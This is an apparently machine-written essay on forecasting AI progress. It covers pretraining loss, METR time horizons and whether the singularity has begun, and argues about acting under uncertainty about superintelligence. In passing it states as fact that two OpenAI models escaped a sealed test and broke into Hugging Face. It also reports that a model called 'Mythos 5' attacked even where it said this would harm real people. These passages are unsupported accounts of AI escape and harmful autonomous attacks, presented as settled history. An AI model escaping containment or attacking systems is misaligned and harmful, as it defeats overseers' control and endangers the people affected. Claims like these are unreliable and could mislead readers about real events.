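Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to be useful. The score, called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics.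 If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who extended the old line at the start of 2026 would have expected a fall of 0.15 to take nearly seven years, but at the new rate it takes just under one.

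The break may have had ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the surprise came from human engineers solving engineering problems and had nothing to do with minds greater than ours. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the break is partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his concern but doubts it.

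Other measures of progress give conflicting evidence about when it sped up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why two capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration on three of four measures, around the time when models began to reason at length before answering. A blogger argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that progress in OpenAI's models and in Anthropic's sped up once each, by a factor of about two, but more than a year apart. Anyone tracking only the world's best model at any given time would have missed this.

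People most wanted to know what new models would be able to do, and they could not have predicted that even from a smooth loss curve. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's graph. It also notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

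Yudkowsky's remark is about loss, and forecasters have had some success with other methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes reasonable forecasts of some abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The forecasts were based on training compute and scores on existing benchmarks, which worked much better than model size.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year. For more recent models the doubling time is closer to three and a half months, which multiplies it by about ten. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling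 time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The difficulty of extending a model's time horizon also depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters therefore know more about how fast time horizons have been rising than about what a given time horizon means, and they can't tell from either when the rate of increase will change again.

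### Whether the singularity has begun

Sam Altman has said more than once that the singularity has begun. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, he wrote that we were "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. But he also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could figure out novel insights, and that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He was right about the insights, as AI systems' work in mathematics showed in 2026. Since he correctly predicted the next year's most important development in AI, he had not passed the point at which prediction fails, at least for that question.

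On 25 July 2026, Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and said he expected it to be "hugely positive". That expectation is also a forecast about what follows. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed with Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that a singularity needs a system that repeatedly improves itself and a machine intelligence that exceeds ours. Developers fix a model's internal numbers when they finish training it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Riemer and Peter also deny that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, because machines far exceed us at some tasks and fail at others that any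 child can do. They mention, in a definition they attribute to Vinge, that humans can no longer predict or control what happens, but they don't use this in their argument against Altman.

If the singularity is defined by unpredictability, neither argument settles whether it will happen. Deep Blue's opponents couldn't foresee its moves, even though it did not redesign itself during a game. Nor does intelligence have to form a single scale, since a machine might be better than people at the particular kinds of thinking that shape events. Riemer and Peter's point about self-improvement has also become weaker since July. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets METR's evidence as showing that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research, though he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". However, people still start every training run, as Riemer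 and Peter say.

The definition requires both that minds more capable than ours are shaping events and that people have lost their foresight because of it. Mathematics comes closest to meeting both conditions. AI systems are now proving results that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and Fortnow has given up predicting what they will prove next. But nobody in 1990 could have predicted which famous conjecture would be settled next either, and the clearest change since then is in how many are settled each month.

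Elsewhere there is little sign that foresight has failed. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the ten best bots did far better than the whole field of 274, and individual professionals took the top four places. Skill would not have made such a difference if nobody could have foreseen the events in question. The questions covered only a few months, so the results are not evidence about the 2030s. But a singularity that had already begun should affect forecasts for this autumn, so by this definition it has not begun. The limit of prediction is closest for AI itself, where a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of seven about the pace of pretraining within a year, and could have got the pace right without knowing what the next model would be able to do.

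## What not knowing implies about good and bad outcomes

Whether an outcome is predictable is logically independent of whether it is good, so a singularity defined by unpredictability could be good or bad. Some people nevertheless conclude from our ignorance that there is no cause for alarm, and others that we should expect the worst. Still others conclude that the good and bad possibilities cancel out, or that nobody can tell which actions would help. These conclusions conflict even though they share a premise, so each must depend on some assumption beyond our inability to predict.

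### No cause for alarm

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. The printing press brought enormous benefits and, arguably, a century of religious wars, and Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including existential catastrophe (human extinction or something about as final).

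The reassuring part of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI.
2. If nobody can foresee them, every specific scenario is unlikely.
3. Human extinction is a specific scenario.
4. So human extinction is unlikely, and we needn't be very alarmed about it.

The third premise is false, because many different scenarios could lead to extinction. Suppose there are 200 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 0.5%. If humanity dies out in 60 of them, the probability of extinction is 30%, even though each scenario is very unlikely. Even if extinction were unlikely, that wouldn't be enough to conclude that it isn't alarming, since few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing.

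In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion. You could list 100 such possibilities, only one of which is that they kill everybody, but that wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely or equally specific.

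Alexander also considers whether past cases could justify the calm. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he counters that about a dozen times, one human or prehuman species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and the successor always wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count is dubious, because some of these species lived alongside their successors for a very long time, and a species that gradually turns into another has not been killed by it. Still, Alexander's argument requires only that someone has to choose which past cases are relevant, and that uncertainty about the outcome is no basis for choosing.

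Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that this was a "gross misrepresentation" of what he wrote. He complained that Alexander had ignored competition with China, Knightian uncertainty (where nobody can assign a probability) and, above all, Cowen's point that AI is coming anyway. Cowen's original essay says there is no "ongoing stasis" option, so people should ask whether they will get something in return for the upheaval.

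Cowen is right that his essay contains more than the fallacy, but the rest of his case relies on predictions. He expects AI to arrive whatever its critics do, thinks it is better for America to lead than China, and believes the good effects will considerably outweigh the bad. These views may be correct, but a radical agnostic has no basis for them. Knightian uncertainty doesn't help him either, because if nobody can attach a probability to extinction, he can't call it a "distant possibility".

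Cowen still doubts that AI can be stopped. When a friend asked him in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow its advance, he answered, "Not much." Even if he is right, that is no reason to expect a good outcome. People can still prepare for what they can't stop, as they do when they board up their windows before a hurricane. Cowen accepts something like this, since he supports work on making AI safe and has helped to fund it.

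He has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. People can give this advice and still be worried. For someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a 90% chance that AI shares triple in value, the shares would be a good purchase, because a bet on everyone dying could never pay anyone.

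### Expecting the worst

Others think ignorance should make us pessimistic, because so few of the possibilities are ones that people would like. If you rearranged the atoms in a room at random, you would almost never get a living person. A post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, *counting arguments in ai safety*, describes a similar argument about goals:

1. A superintelligence will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals.
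2. Only a tiny share of those goals are compatible with our survival.
3. We have no good reason to think that training favours that share.
4. So a superintelligence will probably have a goal that is incompatible with our survival.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies what it calls the "Anna Karenina principle" to giving a machine a goal that matches what people want. Under this principle, there is only one way to get the goal right and many ways to get it wrong. (Tolstoy's novel begins by saying that happy families are all alike.) "Only one way" seems too strict, since people could presumably live well in many different worlds. But even if there were millions of right goals, the wrong ones could still outnumber them.

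The argument treats the share of possible goals that are good as a probability. That is reasonable for a raffle, which has a definite number of tickets, each with the same chance. Possible goals don't come in a definite number, and the share that are good depends on how you count them. You could weight every goal equally, give more weight to goals with short descriptions, or count the possible settings of a neural network according to the goal each one produces.

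The post uses Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle, to show how much this matters. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line from one point on the circle to another is longer than a side of the triangle. If you pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. All three methods are random, and the puzzle doesn't specify which to use.

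One commenter defends the argument by saying that the choice of how to count hardly matters for AI, because almost any method gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone deliberately builds human values into it. The post's author replies with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would give it legs. Yet plenty of intelligent animals have legs, because evolution doesn't pick DNA sequences at random.

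Training doesn't pick at random either. Suppose you train a neural network on about a thousand sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, so the network could get every training example right and still answer the rest in an astronomical number of ways, nearly all of them wrong. If training picked among these at random, you would expect the network to fail on new sums. In practice, networks can learn to add. This is good evidence against treating the third premise as a safe default, but it doesn't show that training favours good goals. A system could do well in training because it shares its designers' goals, or because it has learned what they reward.

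The commenter who defends counting seems to agree that training matters more. Using figures invented for illustration, they put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in a number with about 10,000 digits. They then raise it to about 20% for a network trained on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. If training can make that much difference, we can infer very little about the final probability from the original count.

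The number of possible bad goals matters even less if designers choose the goal. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they give a machine the goal they intend, and a 90% chance that this goal is good. Even if every failure is a disaster, the chance of a good outcome is 63%. It would still be 63% if there were a trillion more terrible goals that no designer wanted. The pessimist would need evidence that designers are likely to fail or to want something bad. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers both dangers, since a machine that reliably does what somebody wants is also a powerful tool for anyone with bad intentions.

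Designers who fail to give a system exactly the right goal may still come close. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal, but would hardly be a catastrophe. To expect a disaster, you need a reason to think that the system's goals will be badly wrong. He doubts that capable systems will make the crude mistakes that pessimists often describe. In one example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine gives everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it answered that it would not and that its aim would be to end suffering.

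That is weak evidence about what a model would do, since Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said that attacking would harm real people. It is also unclear how good a world with slightly wrong values would be. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile", that a small error in values could ruin the outcome, just as one wrong digit in a phone number connects you to a stranger. A mind that shared all human values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. If he is right, that is a good reason for pessimism, but his argument is a claim about what people value, and we can't infer it from our ignorance.

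### Letting good and bad cancel out

A more neutral response is to apply the principle of indifference, under which you should consider possibilities equally likely if you have no reason to favour any of them. Since we have no reason to expect a good outcome more than a bad one, we should give each a probability of 50%. Alexander relies on this principle when he says that if you are asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", and have no idea what either word means, you should answer 50%. If the good outcome is worth 100 and the bad one −100, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, so on this view the singularity should neither worry nor encourage us.

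The principle gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities, even if what you know stays the same. If the possibilities are good and bad, each gets 50%. If you add "about the same as now", each gets a third. If you divide the bad outcomes into extinction, slavery and neglect but don't divide the good ones, good gets a quarter. You can't avoid this by giving 50% to every statement you know nothing about, because "the bloxor is red", "the bloxor is blue" and "the bloxor is green" would then add up to 150%.

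The principle of indifference works for dice because a die's six faces are nearly identical, which gives us a positive reason to consider them equally likely. "Good for people" and "bad for people" have no such symmetry, and we have some evidence about which is more likely. A good future needs many things to go right together, which is a reason for pessimism, but most people who build machines want them to be useful, which is a reason for optimism. It would be a coincidence if these considerations balanced exactly.

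Even if good and bad outcomes were equally likely, their values might not be equal in size. If a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one −1,000, the expected value is −450. An expected value of zero wouldn't make the outcome unimportant either. If you had to toss a coin to decide whether you lost your house or won a second one, you would probably care about the result and look for a way out of the toss. Your choice of action could also still change the expected value. With outcomes worth 100 and −100, raising the chance of the good one from 50% to 55% would raise the expected value from zero to 10.

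### Whether any action is better

If we can't predict the consequences of anything we do, perhaps we can't compare actions either. The philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that this is true of ordinary life. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who spares a pregnant woman about 2,100 years ago. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Most actions have effects like this, because slight changes in when people meet affect which children they have, and those children affect later generations, so the foreseeable effects of an action are a tiny part of the total.

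Lenman's target was consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. An action is better than another only if its total consequences are better.
2. Nobody can tell which action's total consequences are better.
3. So nobody can tell which action is better.

Lenman rejected the first premise. He thought people have reasons to act that don't depend on what happens in 2,000 years, and that it was obviously good of the bandit to spare the woman. You can likewise know that you should keep a promise or avoid poisoning a river without forecasting how doing so will affect superintelligence.

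Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), disputed the second premise for some actions. If you help an old lady across the road, you will delay some traffic and perhaps change who is born. But for every story in which helping leads to a future tyrant, there is an equally plausible one in which it prevents one. Greaves thinks it is reasonable in such cases to treat these possibilities as equally likely, so they cancel out and you can decide based on the benefit to the old lady. This is a more careful use of the principle of indifference, because it relies on a real symmetry between the two actions.

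In harder cases, the reasons on each side are different and you don't know how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and one of her examples is giving to a charity that prevents malaria. Saving lives may change the size of the population, which would have many further effects, some good and some bad. You have evidence about these effects, so you can't assume that they cancel out.

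In decisions about superintelligence, it is often unclear which option is better. Suppose a government is considering delaying the training of more capable models by a year. Researchers would have longer to make them safe, but less careful developers might ignore the delay and take the lead. Chips would also pile up, and developers might use them all at once when the year ended. You could study these considerations for months and still not know whether the delay would help. If somebody then offered a small extra benefit, such as a slightly cheaper way to enforce the delay, you probably still wouldn't know. That suggests you never thought the two options were exactly equal, because a small benefit would break an exact tie.

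Unawareness makes the problem harder still. You are unaware of a possibility if it has never occurred to you, at least in any useful detail, so you can't give it a probability. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason in this situation in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). Suppose you list every consequence of a policy you can think of, and the total benefit is 60. If the consequences missing from your list could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, you can infer very little from the 60 unless you have reason to think the missing ones roughly balance. Any list of a singularity's consequences would miss a great many, because a singularity would depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

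One objection is that this argument would also stop you from catching a bus, since a bus ride might have terrible consequences that you have never considered. People who take unawareness seriously can reply that millions of bus rides have gone much as expected, whereas nobody has lived with superintelligence. But no two situations are exactly alike, and good forecasters do better than chance even on political crises without a close precedent. The difference between a bus ride and a singularity seems to be one of degree, but it is so large that ordinary decisions don't show that we can judge our effects on the world after superintelligence.

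### A chance between 10% and 90%

Suppose you can build a machine, and the outcome will be worth either 100 or −100. Leaving things as they are is worth 0. You think the probability of the good outcome, p, is between 0.1 and 0.9, but you can't narrow it down further, so you have to decide whether to build the machine without a single value for p.

The expected value of building the machine is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. This is −80 if p is 0.1, zero if p is 0.5, and 80 if p is 0.9. If you don't know p, you have a range of expected values and need a further rule to decide what to do.

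One rule is to average over the range as if every value of p were equally likely. A cautious rule is to compare options by their lowest expected value, and a bold rule is to compare them by their highest. The regret rule is to work out the most each option could fall short of the best choice for the true value of p, then pick the option for which that shortfall is smallest. A more permissive rule, which philosophers call maximality, is to exclude an option only if some other option is better for every value of p in the range.

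The table shows their advice, first for the basic example and then with a guaranteed bonus of 1 for building the machine, which makes the range −79 to 81.

| Rule | Basic example | With a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the range | Tie (0 against 0) | Build (1 against 0) |
| Highest worst case | Don't build (−80 against 0) | Don't build (−79 against 0) |
| Highest best case | Build (80 against 0) | Build (81 against 0) |
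| Smallest possible regret | Tie (80 against 80) | Build (79 against 81) |
| Maximality | Either | Either |

Every rule starts from the same facts and the same ignorance, so unpredictability can't settle which one to follow. Averaging applies the principle of indifference again, this time to the values of p. The cautious rule can be extreme. If p were between 0.49 and 0.99, the expected value would be between −2 and 98, and you still wouldn't build under this rule. Maximality avoids both problems but often leaves the decision open.

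The rules agree more often when you compare different ways of building the machine. Suppose a safety measure costs 2 and raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.05, whatever p is. The expected value rises by 10, for a net gain of 8. All five rules then favour building with the measure over building without it, even though you have no idea whether to build at all. But you need to know that the measure helps. If it could change the chance by anything from −0.05 to 0.05, its net effect would be between −12 and 8, and the rules would disagree again.

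Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway would also change the calculation. Suppose that if you don't build the machine, a rival will, with a chance of success 0.05 lower than yours. Not building is then worth 10 less than building for every value of p, so building is the better choice under all the rules. But your rival may believe the same about you, and then you will both build a machine that neither of you would have built without a rival.

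Suppose a study could reveal the true value of p before you decide, but would lower your payoff by 1. You would then build only if p was above 0.5. Averaged over the range, this is worth 20 before subtracting the 1, so the study is well worth doing. You would also choose the study under the regret rule, since you could never do more than 1 worse than the best choice. You would skip the study and not build only under the most cautious rule, because you might lose 1 just to confirm that you shouldn't build.

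*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the EA Forum, draws a similar conclusion about superintelligence. It argues that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long. It concludes that this risk calls for urgent research and precautions. This is almost the opposite of Cowen's advice to take the plunge, although both start from uncertainty. The essay's argument is better because it states the probability and the stakes it depends on.

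One commenter objects that nobody can usefully research a technology that doesn't exist. In the example, a study that revealed nothing about p would waste 1. It is fair to require that the research be able to reveal something about p, but this condition is easier to meet now that researchers can experiment on models that behave dangerously. They replayed Mythos 5's attack in simulations and learned something about how such systems go wrong without waiting for a superintelligence.

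### Steering without foresight

If the strong claim were true, nobody could meet that condition for the world after superintelligence. Bostrom argued in 1998 that if we were convinced such knowledge is impossible to get, trying to steer towards a good singularity would be pointless, because we couldn't anticipate how our actions now would affect the world afterwards.

This limits what supporters of the strong claim can recommend, though it doesn't refute the claim, which could be both true and depressing. They can't cite benefits after the singularity as a reason to rush towards it, or a disaster after it as a reason to delay it. They could still want to delay it because they value the years before it, as someone might put off a compulsory journey to an unknown country.

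Hanson was more concerned about the effect on research. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped many intelligent people from thinking seriously about anything past a certain point. Sandberg had similarly complained that many discussions ended when somebody declared that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as religious believers end an inquiry by saying, "It is the Will of God."

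People who believe that nothing can be known about a world with superintelligence may not try to learn about it, so they won't find out if they are wrong. Hanson and Sandberg were describing what people did with this idea, which isn't evidence about whether it is true. But by continuing to think about such a world, people have since found some things that can be known about it, such as the limits set by physics and the usefulness of resources for many goals.

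Vinge called such speculation "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow. The condition makes sense because people could compare their guesses with events and change course during a transition that lasted years. If it lasted only an afternoon, they would have to rely on what they had worked out beforehand, which is arguably a reason to start speculating even earlier.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing early even though much of what is coming is unforeseeable. In its thought experiment, the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 take place in ten years, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Even a determined forecaster in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the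 century's main challenges, and the paper acknowledges that its own list of future challenges may leave out most of the new technologies.

Some of its proposals don't depend on knowing which challenges will arise. They include spreading data centres across democratic countries, so that no small group gains too much power, and building AI tools that help people make decisions. A town can pay for a fire brigade without knowing which house will burn down. But general precautions can still backfire. Making AI more widely available could give more reckless people access to it, so somebody has to judge whether the benefit outweighs that risk.

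Uncertainty doesn't make such work less urgent. Wood, writing for Transpolitica, imagines that a terrorist has connected a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but the result will clearly be devastating. If the chance that it has not gone off halves every 30 days, it has about a 15% chance of exploding in the next week and a more than 99.9% chance of exploding within a year. The bomb squad would therefore need to start work immediately, even without a better forecast.

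The analogy shows that an event can be both unpredictable and urgent, but it doesn't show that the singularity is dangerous. In Wood's example, people know the bomb will do harm but don't know when. With the singularity, they also don't know whether the result will be good or bad. A closer analogy would be a sealed tank that will open at a random time and release either a medicine or a poison gas into a city's air. It would still be urgent to find out what was inside, but only if engineers could tell the medicine from the gas and replace the contents before the tank opened.
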